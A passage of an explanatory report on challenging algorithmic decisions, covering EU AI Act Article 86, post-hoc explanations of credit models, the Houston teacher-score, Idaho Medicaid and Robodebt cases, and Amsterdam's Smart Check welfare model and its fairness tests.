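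The GDPR right covers only fully automated decisions, although Freiesleben and colleagues note that the Court reads "decision" broadly in credit scoring. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies where a human makes the decision on the basis of an AI system's output, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*. The person affected can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, confirms that these include systems for judging people's creditworthiness.

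On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the EU has postponed other duties in the Act. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and moved the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. But the delay for credit scoring covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

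The delayed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that until December 2027 no system officially has that status, so Article 86 applies to none. An applicant could reply that the Act already lists credit scoring by name. The applicant's reading seems more natural, but a court may have to decide.

### Four levels of error

An applicant can receive everything these laws promise and still be unable to get a refusal reversed. Freiesleben and colleagues set out to explain why. They imagine a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, and that approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above some threshold τ. For a person with facts *x*, the true chance is *p(x)*. The bank doesn't know it and has to use its model's estimate, applied to whatever facts are on file. Its decision can then be open to challenge at four levels, from the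 weakest grounds to the strongest:

1. The model's estimate is wrong for some possible applicant who closely resembles Aisha.
2. The bank's decision is wrong for some possible applicant who closely resembles her.
3. The decision is wrong for Aisha herself, because her true facts put *p(x)* above τ and the bank refused her.
4. The decision is wrong about what would have happened, because she would have repaid.

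If Aisha's file is correct, an error at level 3 implies one at level 2, because the group of people who closely resemble Aisha includes Aisha herself. An error at level 2 implies one at level 1, because a decision can't be on the wrong side of the threshold unless the estimate is off. Neither implication holds in reverse. Most models are wrong about somebody, so an error at level 1 or 2 is no reason to reverse Aisha's refusal.

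Level 4 is separate from this chain. A bank can have the facts right and still be wrong about whether someone will repay, since a person with a 95% chance of repaying may lose her job and default. Freiesleben and colleagues rank Level 4 highest because the bank ultimately cares about repayment.

### What post-hoc explanations can prove

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the applicant's facts that would have changed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues generated such explanations from a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. Their model, a large decision tree, had refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 Deutschmarks and would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for more money shouldn't improve anyone's chances, so the model has clearly made a mistake, though the mistake might be the approval rather than the refusal.

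They illustrate the point with an artificial example. Each applicant has a number between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying, and the bank wants to approve everyone above 0.5. Its faulty model approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. The bank refuses an applicant at 0.2 and gives her the counterfactual explanation that she would have been approved at 0.25. She objects that such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, but her refusal was correct and the mistake is the approval at 0.25, which is also below 0.5.

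The same holds for LIME, a method that fits a straight line to the model's estimates around one applicant to show which facts raise or lower them. The line slopes downwards for an applicant at 0.6 in the example, although a higher *x* actually means a better borrower. The estimates are therefore wrong, but the model still decides correctly about everyone within 0.1 of her. A third method, Anchors, finds a rule that determines the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. If that rule conflicts with one the applicant knows to be sound, she has shown at most that the model decides some similar case wrongly.

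All this depends on the applicant's intuitions being correct, and they often aren't. She may expect a higher income to always help, but very high incomes sometimes come from unpredictable self-employment.

Whether these results count against explanations depends on what an explanation is for. By Huang and Grote's triggering standard, the odd result at 1,382 marks is surely enough to make someone at the bank take another look. They too have doubts about counterfactuals, which they consider inefficient for finding errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people test a limited number of changes they choose themselves, instead of only the one the lender's software picks.

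An interpretable model is open to part of the same criticism. Aisha could see from a published scorecard that a three-year-old account earns 20 points, but she would need figures on how people with accounts that old had repaid to judge whether 20 is fair. Still, a scorecard has the advantage of showing the whole model, not just the part around one applicant. Anyone who saw the full range of approvals in the artificial example would notice that the bank was refusing its best customers, those above 0.75, and could correct the model, as the doctors could correct the asthma term.

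The German records also show why a lender shouldn't compare models by accuracy alone. A small tree, at most three questions deep, classified about 73% of the test applicants correctly, and the large tree about 68%. Approving everyone, without using a model, would have been correct for about 70%. Freiesleben and colleagues had let the large tree overfit on purpose, so it doesn't represent a good black box well.

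These percentages mean that the small tree wrongly refused 10 of the 140 good borrowers, and the large tree 37. But the small tree also approved about 44 of the 60 bad borrowers, compared with 27 for the large tree. A bank that loses far more on a default than it earns on a good loan might still prefer the large tree.

### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three grounds for reversing a decision: an error in the file, disagreement between equally good models, and an overlooked fact. An error in the file gives Aisha the most direct argument. If the bank trusts its model, and the model approves her once the debt figure is corrected, the refusal was wrong. The bank could deny this only by doubting a model it uses for everyone else.

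Aisha still has to prove the true figure, but she doesn't need the scorecard if the bank lets her query the model with that figure. Queries reveal more about a simple model than about a complex one. If each of the five facts on the scorecard has four possible bands, 16 queries that return the score are enough to work out every difference in points. A model in which all five facts interact could require querying all 1,024 combinations. A lender that wants to keep its scorecard secret therefore has a reason to limit queries, but Aisha would need only one or two.

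A refused applicant depends almost entirely on the bank to learn whether equally good models disagree about her case. The bank has to train the other models, choose them without regard to her, and tell her how many would have approved her. A published scorecard gives her no information about the models the bank could have used instead.

The argument about overlooked facts rests on the principle that a decision should take account of all the available evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that adding facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the bank makes the best possible use of them. In practice, a bank has no model for whatever new facts an applicant raises. An applicant with ten years of punctual rent payments has to argue that they matter enough to change the decision, and an employee has to judge whether they do.

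It is easier to see that rent is missing from a short scorecard than from a model with hundreds of inputs. But a short scorecard also leaves out more facts, so a bank that chooses one for its clarity should expect more appeals about missing facts and employ people who can judge them.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all this evidence already. It lets people express their point of view, which could include new facts, and its right to an explanation could cover queries and the disagreement between models. The ruling in CK's case supports this reading only in part, because the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. That is a counterfactual, which Freiesleben and colleagues consider too weak to reverse a decision.

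Lenders can object that training extra models and answering every submission would be expensive, and that queries could expose their secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't support a proper challenge, it may be questionable whether the lender should automate the decision at all. However, sending applicants the facts on file is much cheaper than training a hundred models.

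## Formulas challenged in court: teacher scores, care budgets and welfare debts

An American lender must tell an applicant why it refused her. Teachers in Houston, disabled adults in Idaho and welfare recipients in Australia were given less explanation when public bodies used formulas to end their jobs, cut their care or demand money from them. It took courts, tribunals and a public inquiry to establish what was wrong.

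Four obstacles can stop a person from challenging a formula. The mathematics may be too complex for her to redo, or the formula's owner may keep it secret. The data may be bad in ways she can't see. And even if she finds a mistake, there may be no reviewer with the power to correct it. A simpler system directly addresses only the complexity, so its value depends on which obstacles she faces.

### Houston's teacher scores

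From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many teachers partly on a "value-added" score, meant to measure how much a teacher improves her pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the score with its EVAAS system. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the system broadly compared the improvement of a teacher's pupils with the state average for the same grade or course. It then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of how much chance alone might have changed it. The district counted a teacher as ineffective if the result was below −2.

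Suppose two classes each improve by three points less than the state average, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.4. Their teachers would score −1.88 and −2.14, and only the second would be rated ineffective. The teachers' expert said there was no meaningful difference between −1.99 and −2.01, but the two scores led to different ratings.

In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15% of its ineffective teachers. Between 20% and 25% of these teachers left in each of the three school years to 2014. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, arguing that teachers couldn't defend themselves against scores they couldn't check.

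SAS treated its method as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which did not audit the scores. The union's expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that it could not recalculate one teacher's score alone, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for every teacher, and that might change everyone else's results.

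In May 2017, Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests. An appeals court had overturned the dismissals because the laboratory had destroyed the samples, so the controllers could not have them retested. Smith thought the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores for themselves. He did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the body must give up the policy, but the company can keep the algorithm secret.

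The district had asked to win without a trial. Smith refused on this claim, leaving it undecided, but agreed on the others. The teachers had also argued that the scores were unstable and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. His ruling therefore supports a teacher's right to check that a score was calculated correctly, but not a right to a score that measures good teaching.

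The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, set up a panel with teachers to discuss appraisals, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017) reprinted a union statement predicting that dismissals based on the scores would end in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

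Houston's teachers faced both complexity and secrecy, and publishing the method would not have been enough to let them recalculate their scores. A teacher with the EVAAS code would also have needed the test results behind every other teacher's score, because the scores depended on one another. Eric Loomis, by contrast, could have recalculated his COMPAS score from a published method if COMPAS is as simple as Rudin suspects.

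A much simpler measure would have solved this. The district could have subtracted a published state average from her class's average improvement. She could have checked the result using only that figure and her own pupils' results, and correcting a mistake would not have changed her colleagues' scores. A company would also have had little to keep secret. But such a measure ignores differences between classes that a more complex model could allow for, so it might have misjudged more teachers.

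With a simpler score, clerks would still have made data-entry mistakes, but a teacher would have had a better chance of spotting them. Texas law already gave her a hearing at which she could question witnesses. Smith did not believe that a hearing officer could freely disregard the score the district used to define "ineffective". But the officer could hardly have ignored proof that it had been miscalculated, and a simpler score would have let her provide that proof.

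### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's formula for setting care budgets was already very simple. Under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, the state helps about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Each year an assessor fills in a form about the help each person needs, for example with eating or using the toilet, and software calculates a budget from the answers.

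The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the US District Court for the District of Idaho gives the example of a woman identified as K.C. The software started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. Further adjustments to the resulting $30,167.94 produced her final budget. Courthouse News reports that the starting figure had previously been $54,965.

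Several participants sued in 2012 after the state cut their budgets. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by their lawyers at the ACLU of Idaho, the state called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets and refused to disclose the formula. The court stopped the cuts and made the state hand over the documents behind its calculations. The state's notices included each person's calculation but not the reason the budget was lower than the year before. A readable calculation shows how the software reached a total, but these people needed to know which of the assessor's answers had changed and on what evidence.

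The lawsuit also revealed where the dollar amounts came from. The state had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In about 30% of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems. Others had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them.

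So the budget tool rested on about a fifth of the original records. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting only from the records left after the first cull.) The state argued that 733 records were enough for its statistics. They may have been, if the others were missing at random, but the state's own analyst found that one region was substantially under-represented because its record-keeping had changed. The judge also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were undiscovered ones.

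A state manager estimated that about 15% of participants might need more than the tool gave them, and the analyst put the share at up to 10%. In a programme of 3,600 people, either estimate could mean several hundred people. The state replied that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but that average doesn't show how many people had budgets that were too small, and the state had never checked.

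Staff used to reconsider budgets when people objected, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed, but the state abolished the process. People with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to object, so this doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were too low, but it is still a very high rate of correction.

The appeals that remained were much weaker. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety" reasons, a phrase that neither the law nor the state had defined, and she gave no reasons when she refused. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change a budget. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian to help them, and the state paid no one specifically to work on appeals.

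At hearings, participants also couldn't use the booklet in which the assessor had scored their abilities. The publisher worried about its copyright, and the state would not allow the booklet. The assessor copied points by hand from page to page and added them up, and an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, which violated due process. This went further than the Houston ruling, which had accepted blunt tools. He gave the state 90 days to produce plans to improve the tool and test it regularly, let participants use the booklet in appeals, define "health and safety", and find each participant a suitable helper before confirming a cut.

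A simpler formula would have removed none of Idaho's obstacles. The formula was already simple addition, but the state kept it secret, and reading it wouldn't have revealed the discarded records. Discovering those took four years of litigation, for which the court awarded the participants' lawyers about $400,000. Simplicity could have made corrections easy, since changing "assistance" to "total support" in one box adds a known amount to the budget. But this helped little while participants couldn't bring the booklet to a hearing and the hearing officer couldn't change the total.

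The state agreed to replace the tool, and the court eventually set a deadline of June 2022. The department chose an assessment called the SIS-A, whose publisher refused to let participants see the user's manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a judge ruled in 2023 that withholding the manual from them throughout the process "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

In 2025 the court held the state in contempt for delays, but its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) accepted that choosing the SIS-A had been reasonable. The participants' lawyers had been in the group that compared the options, and apparently nobody had foreseen a dispute over the manual. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (January 2026) describes the department as "back to square one".

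Any deployer could avoid this failure by asking, before buying a tool, whether the people being assessed may see all of it. In the meantime, the participants have some protection. According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each budget stays at the highest level the person has had since July 2011, and Medicaid pays trained helpers to work on appeals.

### Robodebt's one-sentence rule

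In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Its central rule was simple. The scheme divided a person's annual income by 26, treated the result as their earnings for every fortnight of the year, and reclaimed any benefit that someone with those earnings should not have received.

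But a person's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman is out of work for half the year, claims the benefit and truthfully reports no earnings. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She earns $26,000 over the year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

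| Each fortnight | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Earnings under the rule | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | None claimed |
| Benefit due under the rule | $50 | None claimed |

The rule allows her only $50 for each fortnight without work, because $1,000 is $900 above the limit and half of $900 is $450. By this calculation, the government overpaid her by $450 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, so she gets a bill for $5,850 even though she owes nothing.

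More generally, let B(*y*) be the benefit due to someone who earns *y* in a fortnight, and let Y be her income for the year. If she reported her earnings correctly, the false debt for each fortnight on benefits is

B(*y*) − B(Y / 26)

This is zero if she earned the same amount all year. But people mostly claim when they are earning less than usual, so *y* tends to be below the average and the error tends to count against them. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme's data for the public inquiry, pointed out on Austaxpolicy that students are especially unlikely to have steady earnings, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

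The correct calculation is no harder, because it is the same subtraction with each fortnight's real earnings. The government would have needed those earnings for every person, but the tax office gave it a yearly total. Even an accurate total could not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A person who wanted to disprove a debt might have to find old payslips, since APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

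The scheme ran until November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission found that averaging, as the government used it, gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on how to calculate income. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its conclusion that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

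### Why a provable error lasted for years

Robodebt is strong evidence against the view that simple rules protect people. People could follow its arithmetic without statistical training, and it involved no company's trade secrets, but it did far more damage than Houston's proprietary teacher-scoring system.

The best reply is that the formula's simplicity made its error easy to prove. In *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford told the ANU Reporter that he had warned about averaging in 2017. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, had begun questioning the legal basis for averaging in 2016. They could reject the method itself because they could see that a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. If a black box had produced the debts, a tribunal might have found that one person's figure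 was wrong without learning that hundreds of thousands of others were wrong for the same reason.

This is a good reply, but it makes the delay harder to excuse. According to Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the government had received legal advice at the start that the Robodebt scheme did not fit the legislation. By the end of 2016, the scheme also faced heavy public criticism and several tribunal rulings against it, but it continued for almost three more years.

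The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* describes how the department got away with this. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" of the tribunal, and the department carried on averaging other people's incomes. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. The department didn't appeal, so the rulings stayed unpublished, and the next person with a false debt had no easy way to learn that others had already won.

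The tribunal could therefore correct individual debts but could not make the department change the rule. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same kind of false debt, and 50 of them appeal and win. If each ruling affects only the person who appealed, 950 false debts remain, whereas none remain if the first ruling forces the department to change the rule. A simple rule makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position, so one successful challenge could in principle help them all. Robodebt's victims did not benefit in this way because the department treated every defeat as a single case.

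A simpler system could not have removed this obstacle or fixed the bad data. Robodebt was simple partly because it left out fortnightly earnings, and a more complicated system that collected them would have produced fewer false debts.

Compensation took even longer. In June 2026 a judge approved payments of $475 million to about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). This adds to a $112 million settlement from 2020, from which about 45% of recipients got less than $100, as SBS News reported earlier. The scheme has now cost the government more than $2.4 billion, which is more than the unlawful debts it raised. The new payments are due before the end of 2026 (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). The class action's funder has gone to an appeals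 court over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

Most of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern institutions rather than the choice of formula. The commission did recommend that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms, but Robodebt's critics had understood the rule well enough. Its recommendations on tribunals are more relevant to the delay. It recommended that departments bring important rulings to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier decisions that raise significant points of law. Officials could still disagree with a published ruling, but other people with false debts could also read it.

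## Amsterdam's explainable model for checking welfare applications

Australia's government kept Robodebt going for years after tribunals had rejected its arithmetic. Amsterdam's city government took far more care with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a type of model that people can read, tested it for bias, let journalists examine it, and stopped using it within months of first trying it on real applicants.

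Recent Dutch history explains Amsterdam's caution. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and over six years it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

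When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to do the initial review instead of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and the city said its aim was to keep them out of debt rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible (Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025)).

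### Fifteen inputs instead of 315

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model like the one for pneumonia patients, so a reader could see how much each fact added to the score. It used 15 facts, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity.

The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for investigation, but a flag alone did not lead to refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement employee checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the decision.

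Rotterdam had used a much more complicated model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed it for the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Yet in the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at predicting fraud than picking people at random.

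An advisory committee later found that Rotterdam could only have told a person selected by the model how many of its decision trees had picked her for her age and how many for her living arrangements. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) concluded that this made it practically impossible for residents to object, and advised cities to use simpler methods such as logistic regression. Residents couldn't even tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, one of the auditors' findings that led Rotterdam to pause the model in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center.

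It is unclear how much accuracy Amsterdam gave up by choosing a readable model. Its data may have limited accuracy more than its choice of model did. Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff could interpret the label "investigation-worthy" in different ways. If investigators had been quicker to suspect some groups than others, the model would have learned the same bias. Anyone could see from its curves that an earlier benefit claim raised the score, but not whether this was because earlier claimants made more mistakes or because investigators had checked them more closely.

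### The fairness measure, worked through

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong.

To judge fairness, the city compared each group's false positive share, the proportion of all applicants in the group who were wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on this measure and three others.

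| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 137 of them wrongly. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, 177 of them wrongly. Non-Dutch applicants were therefore about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, which was the measure the city used. The gap was larger by type of nationality, with non-Western nationals almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as Western ones. However, a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant, as the last row shows.

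No adjustment could have made all the rows equal. If *b* is the share of a group that really is worth investigating, then

false positive share = (1 − *b*) × share flagged among those not worth investigating

The published figures imply that *b*, the share of applicants worth investigating, was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose the city had met its target exactly and wrongly flagged 137 in 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. About 403 of the 1,000 were not worth investigating, so the model would have passed the city's test while flagging 34% of them, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating.

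A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in saying that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But when *b* differs between groups, the city's measure and the one in the third row of the table can each be equal across groups only if the model never wrongly flags anyone.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they automate. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality.

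### Reweighting and the live pilot

Amsterdam's model had no term for nationality, so the city could not correct the bias by deleting one term, as doctors could with the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The bias came from facts the model was allowed to use that happened to differ between groups, and reading the curves one at a time would not show how much each fact contributed.

The city therefore changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases were worth investigating. If each of the 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases counts as 1.25, the non-Western total is about 50 cases worth investigating and 50 not. Swapping the weights gives the same totals for the Western cases. Facts that reveal where someone comes from are then much less useful for the model's predictions.

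This worked on the test data, where Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same share of wrongful flags. The city's internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in the share of flags that were wrong grew between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A gap between full-time parents and other people, which the city had not checked, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the model for one characteristic could leave it unfair to people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background.

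In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations went up instead of down, and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

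A plausible reason for the rise in investigations is that more than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. Suppose the true shares were exactly 50% and 7%, and the cases were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Among actual recipients, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which gives 0.096 to 1. The model would then have been sending people to investigators on about a 9% chance that their case was investigation-worthy. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

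Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly. The pilot was small, so chance may account for some of it. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it had wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

The city's own account is more favorable to the model. On its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the city reports that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is a fair description of the bias analysis, given the small sample. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is easier to check than the city's because it published the counts that the city had given it, although the city could not exactly reproduce some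 of its earlier results when it reran them.

The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

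### What could outsiders check?

When Lighthouse Reports asked for documents, code and data in January 2023, Amsterdam sent them at once. The newsroom had fought for more than a year to get such material elsewhere. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back the totals.

The readable model probably made the city more willing to do this, since officials were proud of it. It also gave critics a short list of inputs to argue about. A council of welfare clients objected to the use of birth year, for example, and the developers removed age.

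But the evidence of bias came from counting the people wrongly flagged in each group, which works just as well on a black box. Rotterdam eventually handed over its 500-tree model too. Braun and colleagues tested it by scoring everyone in the data twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and comparing the results. This required access to the model but not an understanding of how it calculated the scores.

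In Sweden, journalists used outcome data to test a welfare model for fairness without seeing the model itself. The Social Insurance Agency had used machine learning since 2013 to pick out parents for fraud checks. It refused to reveal the code, the inputs or its fairness results, saying that cheats could use the information to avoid detection. The journalists instead got data on 6,129 investigations from a supervisory body. Lighthouse Reports' *How we tested outcome data against six different statistical fairness definitions* gives the results.

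In the 1,047 of those cases that the agency had chosen at random, women made no more mistakes than men. Yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women. Amsterdam's training data came from cases that someone had already found suspicious, so it could not support the same comparison. El Aazani and colleagues therefore recommend continuous random checks.

Secrecy did make it harder to stop the Swedish model. The supervisory body concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected the finding. The data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, and the agency withdrew the model that summer. The agency said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*. IMY then closed the case because the model was no longer in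 use. Amsterdam's officials had the same kind of evidence within months and acted on it, but that was a political decision they could also have made about a black box.

The readable model may have helped applicants less than it helped auditors. If Smart Check flagged an applicant because of a wrong figure for her assets, she could have corrected the figure, as Aisha could correct her debts. But if her record was accurate, learning that she was flagged for past benefit claims and several addresses on file would have given her nothing to disprove. The flag did not accuse her of a particular mistake, and the label "investigation-worthy" was too vague for her to show that it didn't apply.

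### Objections to the purpose

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and Deloitte, and all of them approved. It also consulted the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 welfare clients and people representing their interests. City staff gave the council a detailed presentation in late 2021, including the model's inputs and the bias analysis. In March 2022, before the first test, the council advised the city to drop the project.

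The developers removed inputs from the model in response to some of the council's objections, but the council also objected to using such a model at all. It believed that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find them. At that rate, the pilot's 1,600 applications would have included about 48 cases of fraud. The city could fairly reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, and that caseworkers already examined every application. But a clearer explanation of the score would not answer the objection, because members of the council understood the proposal and still didn't want it. They may not be unusual, since benefit recipients in American and British surveys were warier of AI decisions than other people were, and a right of appeal barely helped (Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025)).

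De Zwart also rejected the model's purpose. He doubted that a city could legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its residents will do, and asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't claim it. City councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the city was informing them rather than asking them.

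The city defended Smart Check mainly by comparing it with the caseworkers. In the Algorithm Register, it stated that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost every sensitive characteristic, and was better at choosing which cases to investigate, which spared people needless investigations. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, described the approach as scientific, because the city set out to test whether the model would work and was prepared to stop if it didn't. He doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed, and thought its members feared another scandal.

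It is reasonable to compare a model with the process it replaces. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) would put a value on each good and bad outcome, try to do better overall than the existing process, and compensate people the system wrongly flags. If bias had been Smart Check's only fault, Gelman's approach would offer a strong argument for continuing, because caseworkers were also biased against women and Dutch nationals. But on Lighthouse Reports' figures, the pilot led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding problems, so it also failed Gelman's test.

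The caseworkers have not had to pass any test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that by stopping it, the city also chose to return to a process with known biases. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

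## European rulings against systems that no one can check

Amsterdam's officials chose a readable model themselves, but in other cases European courts have made the choice for governments. The courts ruled out computers that only experts can check and algorithms that rewrite their own rules, so the authorities had to use less capable technology that people could inspect.

### Counting votes in public

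About two million Germans voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap in the 2005 federal election. The machines stored the votes on a memory module, added them up when the polls closed, and kept no paper copy of each vote. Two citizens objected, and after parliament rejected their complaints, they went to Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. The court ruled in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

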